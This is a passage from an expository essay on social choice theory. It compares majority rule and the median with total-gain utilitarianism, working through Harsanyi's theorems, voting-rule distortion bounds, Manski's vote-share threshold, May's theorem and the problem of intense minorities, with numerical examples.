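Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in 1991. The utility numbers in Harsanyi's theorems describe how people choose between gambles. The theorems don't show that these numbers also measure how well off people are, so adding them up might not give total welfare.

Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and a person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility were one tenth of the square root of their welfare. Welfare levels of 0, 25, 81 and 100 would then have utilities of 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. This person is cautious and values 25 for certain as much as an even chance of 100 or 0, although the gamble has an average welfare of 50. Suppose two such people start at 25, and a proposal would raise one to 81 and lower the other to 0. Total welfare would rise by 31, so a classical utilitarian accepts the proposal. Total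 utility would change by 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so Harsanyi's sum with equal weights rejects it. Harsanyi calls his sum utilitarian, but in this case it is a prioritarian sum of welfare.

Harsanyi saw "a close affinity" between the utility of welfare economics and the utility of risky choice. People take risks for things that matter a lot to them, so their gambles are evidence of how much things matter. One way to turn this affinity into an argument is to add the premise that a prudent person thinking only of their own welfare will prefer whichever gamble has the higher average welfare. Utility and welfare then differ only in their units, and the theorem yields a weighted sum of welfare. The cautious person in the example violates this premise. It is plainly reasonable to be cautious about money, since a second million does less for you than the first, but it is much less clear whether it is reasonable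 to be cautious about welfare itself, once the diminishing value of money has been taken into account.

The philosopher John Broome has suggested another reply, which questions what it means for the step from 25 to 100 to be three times as large as the step from 0 to 25. If such a statement has meaning only through how the steps weigh against each other under risk, there is no separate welfare scale for utility to depart from, and the example is meaningless. Sen's side has to point to some other source for the scale, such as introspection about how much better one feels. Without one of these replies to Sen, Harsanyi's theorems support summing some quantity across members, but they don't establish that the quantity is welfare.

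### What follows when only differences are comparable

A separate line of work starts from welfare numbers and studies which comparisons between people are meaningful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds if welfare is cardinal, meaning we know how far apart the options are for each person, but we can't compare one person with another. If we can compare welfare levels, so that it makes sense to call one member worse off than another, a community can follow a Rawlsian rule that favours the worst off. If we can compare differences in welfare between people, it can follow the total-gain rule.

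Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that, if differences of welfare can be compared between people but levels cannot, ranking options by the sum of welfare is the only rule that meets the following conditions. The rule must handle any combination of welfare numbers and rank all the options consistently. Its ranking of two options may depend only on people's welfare under those two. It must ignore people's names, and it must prefer an option that is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

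A small case shows how the proof works. Suppose one option gives three members welfare of 5, 1 and 3, and another gives them 2, 6 and 1, so that both add up to 9. Names don't matter, so we can reorder the numbers from lowest to highest, as (1, 3, 5) and (1, 2, 6). Levels don't matter, so we can subtract 1 from the first number in both options, 2 from the second and 5 from the third. This leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are the same apart from the names, so the two options are equally good. The same steps work for any two options with equal sums. An option with a larger sum is better because it is as good as the smaller one with some welfare added.

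The argument depends mainly on the subtraction, which is legitimate only if comparisons of people's welfare levels are meaningless. Anyone who believes that we can sometimes tell who is worse off will reject it. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Gevers allowed comparisons of levels as well as differences. They added two further conditions, one of which prevents the person who will be best off anyway from always getting their way. The only rules left were those that rank options by total welfare, which may differ in how they break ties, and those that give absolute priority to the worst off.

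### Three scales for measuring a gain

The simplest way to compare gains is to use judgement. A housing committee that gives the ground-floor flat to the applicant in a wheelchair has compared two people's gains, and few people would call its decision meaningless. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons on common-sense, conceptual and practical grounds. He measures gains in a unit proposed by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If one member can perceive twelve steps between the status quo and a proposal, and another four, their gains are 12 and 4. This assumes, questionably, that one perceptible step is worth the same to everybody, so someone with finer perception gets a larger number.

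Judgements will contain errors, but many of them cancel in a large community. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, assumes that the planner has only noisy reports of people's utilities and doesn't know how to convert one person's units into another's. In one of his examples, with 600,000 voters, the proposal that looks best on this poor data has a 99 percent chance of falling short of the true best by no more than about 1 percent of the utility range. This requires a large population, so it doesn't apply to the five households. The errors must also be independent and average out for each voter. If the planner undervalues pensioners' gains by half, adding more pensioners will not correct the error.

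Another approach is to give every member the same range, scoring their worst option 0, their best 1 and the rest in between, and then add up the scores. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens called this rule relative utilitarianism, and in 1999 they derived it from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. Pivato regards it as a partial remedy for members who exaggerate. Its drawback is that a member who barely cares about a decision gets the same range as one whose livelihood depends on it. With only two options, every gain becomes +1 or −1, and the rule is equivalent to majority rule.

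Economists most often measure gains in money. A member's *willingness to pay* for a proposal, technically called the compensating variation, is the largest sum we could take from them once the proposal is in place without leaving them worse off than before. Money provides a common unit, and we can estimate willingness to pay from what people buy. But a dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the same gain in welfare is measured as a larger sum when it goes to someone rich.

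Suppose an outside grant will pay for one project in a town with three residents. Ann is poor, Ben has a middle income and Cora is rich. One unit of welfare is worth $10 to Ann, $20 to Ben and $100 to Cora. The first three columns of numbers show each resident's gain in welfare, as an informed judge would estimate it.

| Project | Ann | Ben | Cora | Total by judgement | Total on 0-to-1 scale | Total willingness to pay |
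|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 12 | 0 | 0 | **12** | 1 | $120 |
| Park | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | **1.5** | $210 |
| Marina | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 | **$420** |

Each scale picks a different project. Judgement favours the clinic because Ann needs it so badly. On the 0-to-1 scale her 12 shrinks to 1, the same as Ben's 4 for the park, and the park wins because everyone gets something from it. In money, Cora's 4 units for the marina become $400, while Ann's 12 for the clinic become $120. (The park would also win a majority vote against either of the others.)

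The marina is a more reasonable choice if money can change hands. Suppose the town builds it, and Cora pays Ann $130 and Ben $70. Ann is then 13 units better off than at the start, Ben 4.5 and Cora 2, and all three prefer this to the clinic and to the park. If Cora pays nothing, Ann gets none of the $420 total.

The 0-to-1 scale has a different weakness. Suppose someone proposes a workshop that would be worth 10 to Ben and nothing to the others. Ben's best option is now 10, so the park falls from 1 to 0.4 on his scale and the marina from 0.25 to 0.1. The totals become 1 for the clinic, 0.9 for the park, 1.1 for the marina and 1 for the workshop. The town switches from the park to the marina because of a project it doesn't build. On the other two scales, the workshop changes nothing.

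### The median beside the mean

Studies of trade, health care and competition between firms usually report the mean willingness to pay for a policy. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey argue that they should report the median as well. The large values that dominate the mean often belong to people with high incomes, and using the median requires no judgement about whose gain is larger.

The median conflicts with Harsanyi's premises, as the lottery over three proposals illustrated. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey avoid this conflict by combining people's choices instead of their utilities. In their model a planner chooses at random, and the chance of choosing an option is a weighted average of how often each group would choose it. In the example with two groups, 90 percent and 30 percent favour the change, so with equal weights the planner adopts it with a probability of 60 percent. Tripling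 the second group's utilities doesn't change that probability. They prove that a planner chooses in this way exactly when the planner respects every agreement among the groups about how often to choose one option over another. If the planner weights everyone equally, the median willingness to pay is the payment at which the planner is as likely to accept the change as to refuse it.

This gives a principled reason to use the median as a measure of welfare. It's less attractive as a way to make decisions, because a planner who follows it will, four times in ten, refuse a change that 60 percent of people want.

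Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey tested the idea on the limits that Japan, under American pressure, placed on its car exports to the United States from 1981. A well-known study by Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes had estimated an average cost of $317 per household that bought a car. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey rebuilt the model and found similar averages, of $319 or $331 depending on which households they counted as likely buyers. The median was zero to the nearest dollar. Judged by the average, the limits seemed to burden car buyers in general, but most buyers lost almost nothing and a minority lost a great deal. The median alone would have been just as misleading, since it would still have been zero if that minority had lost ten times as much.

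## When the median and the total gain pick the same proposal

Japan's export limits cost the median car buyer nothing and the average buyer more than $300. A gap like that doesn't always lead the two rules to different decisions. If members' losses grow in proportion to the distance from their preferred positions, the median position also has the smallest total loss. If losses grow faster than distance, we can work out how much a community gives up by choosing the median. The guarantees about that loss are much weaker when the community must choose between two fixed proposals instead of any point on the scale.

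### Losses in proportion to distance

Suppose the same five households, with positions of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 13, each have a loss equal to the distance between their position and the payment. As the payment rises from 0 in small steps, each step adds to the loss of every household it moves away from and takes the same amount off the loss of every household it moves towards. Between 1 and 2, a step moves towards three households and away from two, so the total loss falls. Between 2 and 4, a step moves towards two and away from three, so the total rises. The total is therefore lowest at 2, the median.

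The same argument works for any odd number of members. With an even number, moving between the two middle positions doesn't change the total, so every point between them is equally good. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, treat this result as well known and add that the mean replaces the median when losses are squared.

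The argument assumes that each unit of distance causes every household the same loss. If the household at 13 loses three times as much per unit as the others do, the total loss is lowest at a payment of 4. If it loses five times as much, the total loss is lowest at 13, its favourite. The median is still 2 in both cases.

### Losses that grow with the square of the distance

The table shows the average loss per household at different payments, first with plain distances and then with squared ones.

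| Payment | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 31 |
| 2 | **3.2** | 26 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 23 |
| 4 | 3.6 | **22** |
| 5 | 4.2 | 23 |

The lowest squared loss is at the mean, 4. To see why, split each household's distance from the payment into its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the payment, counting distances below as negative. Squaring the sum and averaging over the households gives three terms:

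average loss = variance + 2 × (mean − payment) × (average deviation from the mean) + (mean − payment)²

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 22. The middle term is zero because deviations above and below the mean cancel out. That leaves the variance plus the squared distance between the payment and the mean. At a payment of 2, the formula gives 22 + 4 = 26. Pivato notes that people sometimes credit the formula to the seventeenth-century scientist Christiaan Huygens.

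The variance does not depend on the payment, so with squared losses the total-gain rule always picks the proposal nearer the mean. Majority rule picks the one nearer the median if the number of members is odd and each prefers the nearer proposal. The rules therefore disagree exactly when the midpoint between the two proposals lies between the median and the mean. For the households, this happens when the midpoint is between 2 and 4. The rules disagree on a choice between 2 and 4, where the midpoint is 3. Between 2 and 7, the midpoint is 4.5, and both rules keep the fund at 2. Between 0 and 3, the midpoint is 1.5, and both choose 3.

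The average gain from moving to the higher proposal is twice the distance between the proposals, multiplied by the distance from their midpoint up to the mean. For the move from 2 to 4, that is 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 per household, or 20 in total. When the midpoint is only slightly below the mean, the group loses very little by following the majority.

### How far the mean can be from the median

The mean and the median are never more than one standard deviation apart. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is about 4.69 for the households. The proof compares four numbers, each at least as large as the one before.

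The gap between the mean and the median is the size of the average deviation from the median, again counting distances below as negative. It can't exceed the average distance from the median with all distances counted as positive, because the two sides then no longer cancel. That average can't exceed the average distance from the mean, because no point has a smaller average distance than the median. The average distance from the mean can't exceed the standard deviation, because squaring the distances before averaging gives extra weight to the large ones. For the households, the four numbers are 2, 3.2, 3.6 and 4.69.

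Under squared losses, the median at most doubles the lowest possible average loss, which is the variance. The average loss at the median is the variance plus the square of the gap between the median and the mean, and that square is at most the variance. The households are far from this limit, with an average loss of 26 at the median against 22 at the mean, or 18 percent more. Communities that split almost evenly between two positions come much closer. If 51 members want 0 and 49 want 1, the median is 0 and the mean is 0.49, so the average loss is 0.49 at the median and about 0.25 at the mean.

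### Two proposals with nothing in between

These results compare the median with every other point on the scale. But a community often has to choose between two proposals, and both may be away from the median.

Suppose 51 members have a position of 0.99, 49 have a position of 2, and the proposals are 0 and 2. Each member's loss is the distance from their position to the winning proposal, which is the assumption that favours the median most. Proposal 0 wins because the 51 are slightly closer to it. They lose 0.99 each and the other 49 lose 2 each, for a total of 148.5. If 2 had won, the 51 would have lost 1.01 each and the 49 nothing, for a total of 51.5. Each member of the majority is 0.02 better off under 0 than under 2, while each member of the minority is 2 worse off.

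This doesn't contradict the result about the median, because nobody proposed the median position, 0.99. That proposal would have had a total loss of only 49.5, and by the median voter theorem it would have beaten both 0 and 2 in a vote.

With squared losses, the totals are about 246 for the winner and 52 for the loser, a ratio of 4.7. The ratio can reach 5.8 if the minority's position is a little beyond 2, at about 2.41. So the guarantee that the median at most doubles the loss doesn't carry over to whichever proposal wins.

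### How bad can a majority decision be?

Computer scientists define a rule's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the total loss under the rule's choice to the lowest total loss under any available option. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015), in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, studied distortion for members who always prefer the nearer option. They assumed only that distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Their results therefore apply when members' positions span several issues, as well as when they lie on a line.

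For two proposals, the worst ratio under majority rule is 3. Let D be the distance between the winner and the loser, and suppose the loser would have been better.

1. Anyone who voted for the winner is at least as close to it as to the loser. Going from one proposal to the other by way of that member covers at least D, so the member is at least D/2 from the loser.
2. Anyone who voted against the winner loses at most D more than they would have under the loser.
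3. If a share *s* of the members voted for the winner, the average extra loss is at most (1 − *s*) × D. By the first step, D is at most 2/*s* times the average loss under the loser.

The ratio is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − *s*)/*s* = 2/*s* − 1. This bound is 3 for a bare majority, about 2.1 for a proposal that wins 64 percent of the votes and about 1.2 for one that wins 90 percent. In the example with 51 votes, the bound is 2.92 and the actual ratio is 2.88.

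No other rule based only on the votes can improve on 3, unless it uses a lottery. Suppose the vote is evenly split. Whichever proposal the rule picks, its supporters might be almost indifferent, and its opponents might be exactly at the other proposal. The votes would be the same whichever side was almost indifferent.

The bound also gets worse if the winner has less than half of the votes. When members each name one favourite out of ten options, the winner may have only a tenth of the votes, and the formula gives 19. Anshelevich and colleagues proved that this can happen. An option that beats every other in a two-way vote has at least half of the votes against the best alternative, so its ratio is at most 3. For years nobody knew whether a rule could guarantee 3 when majority preferences form a cycle, until Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved in 2020 that one can. *Stable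 Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule that achieves it, called Plurality Veto. Each option starts with one point for every member who likes it best. The members then take turns removing a point from whichever remaining option they like least, and the last option with points wins.

Most recent research is about lotteries. When a vote between two proposals is evenly split, tossing a coin gives an expected ratio of 2 in the worst case, because it is equally likely to pick the better proposal or one with three times the loss. For any number of options, the best guarantee was 2.753 for more than three years, until two independent papers lowered it to 2.5 in 2026. Cai and colleagues then reduced it to 2.1248, and no lottery can guarantee better than about 2.1126. Their rule develops an older idea, in which two players each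 name an option and a random member decides which of the two wins. The best strategy is usually to name options at random with certain probabilities, and the community uses those probabilities for its lottery.

Such a lottery may give some chance to options that most members find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, therefore asked how much a lottery between only two options can achieve. They proved that it can always achieve a distortion below 3, though their proof guarantees only a minuscule improvement. They also point out that no such lottery can guarantee a distortion below 7/3.

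*Awareness of Voter Passion Greatly Improves the Distortion of Metric Social Choice* (Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu, 2019) raises a more practical objection. People resist random voting procedures, and a good average does little for a community that draws the bad outcome. The community also can't repeat the draw and keep the best result, because it never observes the true losses.

Abramowitz and colleagues suppose that each member reports whether their preference is strong, as well as which proposal they prefer. A preference is strong if the member is at least a certain number of times closer to the preferred proposal than to the other, and the best cut-off is about 2.41 times. The table shows the lowest ratio that any rule can guarantee for two proposals.

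| What the rule uses | Lowest guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|
| Each member's preferred proposal | 3 |
| Each member's preferred proposal, and a lottery | 2 |
| Each member's preferred proposal, and whether the preference is strong | 1.83 |
| Exactly how many times closer each member is to one proposal | 1.41 |

In the example with 51 and 49 members, everyone in the minority but no one in the majority has a strong preference, so one extra mark on the ballot would expose the problem. Even exact ratios leave some error, because a member who is twice as close to one proposal as to the other could be 1 and 2 units away, or 10 and 20. Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, showed that 1.83 remains the limit even if everyone's position is on a line. They also note that the guarantee goes back to 3 if marking a strong preference is optional,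 since members may leave the mark out.

The worst cases also require that a member with the slightest preference always votes accordingly. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, assume instead that people sometimes vote against their own preference, more often when they care less. They measure utility from 0 to 1, and a member whose gain is *g* votes for the proposal with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β*g*)), where a higher β means more accurate votes. If utility falls linearly from 1 at a loss of 0 to 0 at a loss of 2, and β is 5, the 51 members at 0.99 vote for 0 only slightly more than half the time. Almost all of the 49 vote for 2, which wins nearly three quarters of the votes on average. The nearly random votes of people who hardly care mostly cancel out, so those who care more decide the result. This requires members' errors to be independent, because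 if the 51 all follow the same newspaper, they vote as a block again.

### Symmetric communities

If the positions are symmetric, so that every member below the centre has a counterpart equally far above it, the median and the mean are both at the centre. Pivato shows that the total loss is then lowest at the centre for any loss that depends only on distance and rises at an increasing rate, not just for squared distance. When the outcome moves away from the centre, it moves closer to one member of each pair and farther from the other, and the second loses more than the first gains. Between two proposals, both rules therefore choose the one nearer the centre.

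Even when members' positions are symmetric, the two rules can disagree if the members on one side care more. Suppose five households want to pay 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and must choose between 2 and 3. If each household's loss is the distance between the chosen amount and the amount it wants, moving from 2 to 3 makes three households worse off by 1 and two better off by 1, so both rules choose 2. If the two households that want to pay more than 2 mind each unit of distance twice as much, the total gain from moving to 3 is +1, so the total-gain rule chooses 3 while the median rule still chooses 2.

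The agreement can also fail if losses rise at a decreasing rate. Suppose five families on a road must decide where to build a school. Two live at mile 0, one at mile 2 and two at mile 4. Each wants the school next door and hardly minds whether it is three or four miles away, so we can take the loss to be the square root of the distance. The total loss is 5.66 for a school at mile 2 and 5.41 for one at mile 0. Three of the five families would vote for mile 2 over either end, but the total-gain rule puts the school at one end of the road.

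The American economist Howard Bowen applied symmetry to public goods, such as parks and street lights, in 1943. Suppose five residents would share the cost of a park bench equally, and the bench is worth $1, $3, $4, $5 and $7 to them. The bench passes a vote if the median value exceeds each resident's share of the cost, and it is worth its cost if the average value exceeds that share. Both values are $4, so the two tests agree at any price. At $15, each resident pays $3 and the bench passes both. At $25, each pays $5 and it fails both. If the bench were worth $17 to the last resident instead of $7, the average would be $6 and the median would still be $4. A $25 bench would then be worth $30 to the community, but only one resident would vote for it.

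In Bowen's argument, each addition to the park works like the bench, so voting stops at the efficient size. The argument requires equal taxes, which are unusual where incomes differ. Theodore Bergstrom extended the result to unequal incomes in 1979. Suppose taxes are proportional to income, and a household's utility is the logarithm of its private spending plus its taste for parks times the logarithm of the park's size. A household's favourite size then depends on its taste, not its income. If taste is unrelated to income, the efficient size depends only on the average taste, so the vote is efficient when the median and average tastes are equal. Efficiency here means the largest total willingness to pay, which gives more weight to a rich household's gains.

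### Large populations

Few real groups are exactly symmetric. Pivato's 2015 result replaces symmetry with an assumption about how members' utilities arise, and it relies on the population being large.

If a population is concordant for every pair of options, majority voting ranks the options in the same order as total utility. The option with the highest total therefore beats every other option. This holds even if the options don't lie on a single line.

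Pivato argues that large populations are usually concordant. The argument assumes that each member's utilities are an independent draw from the same probability distribution and that, for any two options, the distribution's mean and median gains are nonzero and have the same sign. As the population grows, its own mean and median gains settle close to those of the distribution, so they have the same sign too. Bell-curve distributions meet the same-sign assumption whenever no two options have the same average utility. Another version of the result holds if positions are independent draws from a symmetric distribution and everybody has the same loss function, one that rises at an increasing rate.

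Pivato's 2013 paper gives an example with seven options, 10,000 voters and illustrative values for the distribution. In that example, the chance that any pair of options fails the condition is at most 2.5 percent.

Size alone does not make the two rules agree. A larger population only resembles the distribution more closely, which can make disagreement more likely. Suppose each member has a 60 percent chance of losing 1 and a 40 percent chance of gaining 4. The median gain is −1 and the mean gain is +1, so the distribution fails Pivato's assumption. In a group of five, the majority rejects a proposal that would raise total utility only when exactly two members gain, which happens about 35 percent of the time. In a group of 1,001, the majority does so whenever between 20 and 50 percent of the members gain, which is almost certain.

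Whether agreement is common therefore depends on which distributions are common, and Pivato says that only empirical research can show which are. The car buyers are an example of a lopsided distribution. Proposals that impose a small loss on everyone to prevent a large loss to a few people have the same shape, as do proposals that impose a loss on everyone to give a few people a large benefit.

The mean and the median of the gains, like those of the positions, are at most one standard deviation apart. If the mean gain is larger in absolute value than the standard deviation of the gains, the median gain must therefore have the same sign, and the majority prefers the proposal with the larger total gain. This guarantee needs no assumption about chance, but it applies only when gains vary little between members compared with their average. It does not cover the households' move from 2 to 4 under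 squared losses, where the mean gain is 4 and the standard deviation is about 18.8.

### What a vote count can show on its own

Manski's advice to compare a proposal's vote share with the average utility of the status quo assumes only that utilities run from 0 to 1. It requires no assumption about how gains are distributed, and a little algebra is enough to justify it.

Suppose a share *p* of the community votes for the proposal, and let *a* and *b* be the average utilities of supporters and opponents under the status quo. At best, the proposal raises every supporter to 1 and opponents lose almost nothing, so the loss from wrongly keeping the status quo is at most *p*(1 − *a*). At worst, it lowers every opponent to 0 and supporters gain almost nothing, so the loss from wrongly adopting it is at most (1 − *p*)*b*. The first bound minus the second is *p* − (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*), where the expression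 in brackets is the community's average utility under the status quo. A planner who wants to minimize the maximum loss should therefore adopt the proposal exactly when *p* exceeds that average.

The threshold doesn't depend on who votes for the change. In the earlier example, everyone was at 0.7 under the status quo and 60 percent voted for the proposal, so the planner refused it. If those 60 percent are at 0.5 instead and the other 40 percent are at 1, the average is still 0.7. The possible loss from keeping the status quo rises from 0.18 to 0.30, and the possible loss from adopting the proposal rises from 0.28 to 0.40, so the planner still refuses. When a community is doing badly, minority support can be enough. If everyone is at 0.3 and only 40 percent support a proposal, the planner should adopt it.

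Manski finds the same threshold for a planner who expects the proposal's average utility to fall in the middle of its possible range. A planner who looks only at the worst possible outcome always keeps the status quo, however many people vote for change, because the bottom of the range is never above the status quo. All of this assumes that everyone votes. If people with little at stake stay home, the vote count also reflects how strongly people prefer one option.

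The weakness of Manski's threshold is that it allows for large changes in utility even when a proposal couldn't cause them. A new park bench, for example, won't reduce anybody's utility from 0.7 to 0. The threshold also depends on what 0 and 1 mean. Health economists, whose scale Manski offers as an example, usually set 0 at being dead and 1 at perfect health. Most communities would be well above 0.5 on that scale, so nearly every proposal would need more than half of the votes, even if it had no effect on health.

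We can repeat the calculation with narrower limits by supposing that no member can gain more than G or lose more than L from a particular proposal. The loss from mistakenly keeping the status quo is then at most *p* × G, and the loss from mistakenly adopting the proposal is at most (1 − *p*) × L, so the planner should adopt it when *p* is greater than L/(L + G). When everyone is at 0.7, Manski's limits are L = 0.7 and G = 0.3, which give a threshold of 70 percent. The threshold is one half, which is majority rule, when L equals G, and 75 percent when L is three times G.

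## Equal votes or equal weight for interests

Manski's planner treats a vote as evidence about people's welfare. Most defenders of majority voting defend it for a different reason: it gives every member an equal say. A rule is fair as a procedure if it treats the members properly while they decide, whatever they decide. Its outcomes are good if the members get the policies that serve them best. A coin toss between two proposals is a fair procedure, but it picks the worse proposal half the time. A kind and well-informed king might always pick the better one, but nobody else would have any say.

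The best-known argument for majority rule, and through it for the median, is about procedure. The argument for the total gain is about outcomes.

### From equal power to the median

The argument for the median has five premises:

1. Members are political equals, so swapping the votes of any two members should not affect the decision.
2. The rule should favour neither proposal in advance, so if everyone switched sides, the decision should switch too.
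3. A member's move towards a proposal should never count against it, and should be enough to break a tie.
4. The rule should need to know only which proposal each member prefers, if any, and should give an answer for every combination of votes.
5. When the options lie on a line, the community should settle on one that no majority would replace.

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that satisfies the first four premises. As Hansen (2009) explains in *Kenneth O. May*, May recorded each member as 1 if they favoured the first proposal, −1 if they favoured the second and 0 if they were indifferent. Suppose equal numbers favour each proposal. If everyone switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the decision must stay the same by premise 1 and reverse by premise 2. Only a tie satisfies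 both. If an indifferent member then takes a side, premise 3 breaks the tie in that side's favour, and further supporters can't undo it. Adding premise 5 makes the median position the winner, because Black's theorem shows that it beats every rival in a majority vote when preferences are single-peaked.

Only premise 4 excludes intensity. Under it, a member who would lose their home counts as −1, and so does a member who would lose the price of a coffee. If members reported the size of their gains, the total-gain rule would satisfy the other three premises, because swapping two members' gains leaves the total unchanged, reversing every gain reverses the total, and a larger gain for one member breaks a tie. May's theorem therefore doesn't prove that political equality requires majority rule unless we have already decided to count only which side each member is on.

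One defence of premise 4 is that intensity of preference is a poor guide. Hyland notes in *Majority rule* that a preference may be strong because the person hasn't thought seriously about the alternative, so counting intensity could reward "thoughtlessness and bigotry". Hyland also doubts that any institution could reliably measure justified intensity.

Some votes are about what is true rather than what people want. *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988) questions whether intensity is relevant to such judgements. If a village must decide whether a bridge is safe, the villager who feels surest may well be wrong. Condorcet proved in 1785 that when members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If 101 members are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right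 about 98 percent of the time. This argument is about outcomes, and it doesn't apply to a vote in which members report what suits them.

The other premises have critics too. Premise 1 seems to follow from equal respect, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that this inference assumes roughly equal stakes. When stakes differ greatly, equal votes let people who hardly care overrule those with the most to lose. Hyland gives the opposing argument that if a minority's wishes prevail, each of its members must have had more power than each member of the majority. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can accept this and reply that members of a minority sometimes should have more power.

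Premise 2 is wrong for juries, which should favour acquittal, and perhaps for a town deciding whether to sell land it can never buy back. Its defenders can answer that without such a special reason, favouring the status quo only helps the people it already suits. Premise 3 allows a single vote to change a constitution, but one vote can be decisive under any threshold. Under premise 5, an option that no other can beat may still ruin 49 members out of 100. But choosing it settles the decision, which a community may value if it would otherwise reopen the question every year.

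### From equal consideration to the total gain

The argument for the total-gain rule is shorter:

1. A community should choose the proposal that best serves its members' interests.
2. Every member's interests deserve equal consideration.
3. Equal consideration means that equal gains count equally, whoever receives them, and that a gain twice as large counts twice as much.
4. We can compare the sizes of different members' gains, at least roughly.

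Premise 1 leaves out the value of having a say. People may resent a good decision that someone else made for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that people also have an interest in being recognized as autonomous and in running their own lives, so an account of their interests should include these. This answer won't satisfy someone who thinks that an equal say is a right, because other interests can outweigh an interest in having a say, and rights are supposed to be harder to outweigh.

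Hardly anyone, including supporters of majority rule, rejects premise 2. Hyland traces the case for democracy to the American political scientist Robert Dahl's principle of equal intrinsic worth, which holds that everyone is equally entitled to have their interests weighed. If not everyone can be satisfied, the majority's option at least satisfies more people. This argument counts how many people are satisfied, not how satisfied they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two measures agree if everyone has the same amount at stake. The harder question about premise 2 is whose interests to include. A town that builds an incinerator on its border may weigh all its residents' interests equally but ignore those of people downwind.

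John Rawls's objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) applies to premise 3. A person who goes to the dentist accepts pain now for comfort later in the same life. When a community adds up gains and losses, the people who lose aren't the people who gain, and nothing compensates them. A utilitarian can reply that a community that never lets one person's gain outweigh another's loss could hardly ever act, since almost every policy hurts somebody. That reply justifies some trade-offs between people, but not necessarily at a rate of one to one, and prioritarians use a different rate.

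Premise 4 depends on the choice of scale, and judgement, a common range and money can each point to a different project.

### A lukewarm majority and a passionate minority

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Dahl described a model of democracy in which the option that more people prefer always becomes policy. One problem he raised for this model was intensity. He asked, "What if the minority prefers its alternative much more passionately" than the majority prefers its own? Balinski and Laraki quote this passage in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (2017).

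Hyland describes a community of 100 in which 51 members slightly prefer A to B, while the other 49 believe, correctly, that A would be a disaster for them. Suppose A gives each of the 51 a gain of 1 and each of the 49 a loss of 30. The median gain is +1, so A wins the vote, although the total gain is −1,419.

With 51 votes to 49, the majority's choice produces a net loss if the minority's average loss is more than about 1.04 times the majority's average gain. The threshold rises to 1.5 times with 60 votes to 40, and to 9 times with 90 to 10. Differences in intensity therefore matter most in close votes.

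In a 1960 textbook, Henry Mayo conceded that letting a lukewarm majority overrule passionate dissenters would offend common sense and fair play. But he called the example artificial and thought such a case would not arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. Dahl thought that probably nobody would want majority rule in every situation. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, complained that neither Mayo nor Dahl gave a moral reason, since Dahl had appealed to political stability. Morgan (1957), in *A Postscript to Professor Dahl's "Preface"*, had already criticized Dahl for leaving the ethical questions unexplored when they seemed to be the central ones.

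According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' notes, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, and that neither judicial review nor the US Senate did. The Senate gives residents of small states extra weight whether or not they care more about the question. Dahl thought minorities were safe mainly because most citizens, and the politicians they elected, already agreed on basic values.

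Kendall and Carey begin with two couples deciding how to spend the evening after dinner. Three of them don't much mind what they do, but Mr Smith is exhausted, has listened to music all afternoon and only wants to sit and chat. It seems fair and sensible to let him have his way. Kendall and Carey agree that a democracy that ignores strong feelings is unstable and loses cooperation it needs, but they deny that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They think the most a political system can do is let each side foresee how the other will react, and that such foresight is too much to ask of ordinary voters in an election.

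This argument rests on prudence, and it gives no protection to a minority that is too poor or too resigned to make trouble, however much those people stand to lose. The total-gain rule counts their losses in full.

### Two camps of nearly equal size

Suppose 51 members want a payment of 0 and 49 want a payment of 10. The median is 0 and the mean is 4.9. If two of the 51 switch to wanting 10, the median jumps to 10, while the mean rises only to 5.1. The median also jumps to 10 if three of the 51 miss the vote through illness.

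It may seem obvious that 4.9 is a better decision than either end, but it doesn't always have the smallest total loss.

| Payment | Total distance | Total squared distance | Total square root of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **490** | 4,900 | **155** |
| 4.9 | 500 | **2,499** | 224 |
| 10 | 510 | 5,100 | 161 |

With squared losses, the total-gain rule chooses 4.9, which nearly halves the loss. With plain distances, it chooses 0, as the median rule does, and both rules jump to 10 if two members change sides. The jump does little harm to the total because the worse end is only about 4 percent worse. The last column fits projects that are useless when half finished, such as a bridge, for which the compromise is the worst choice.

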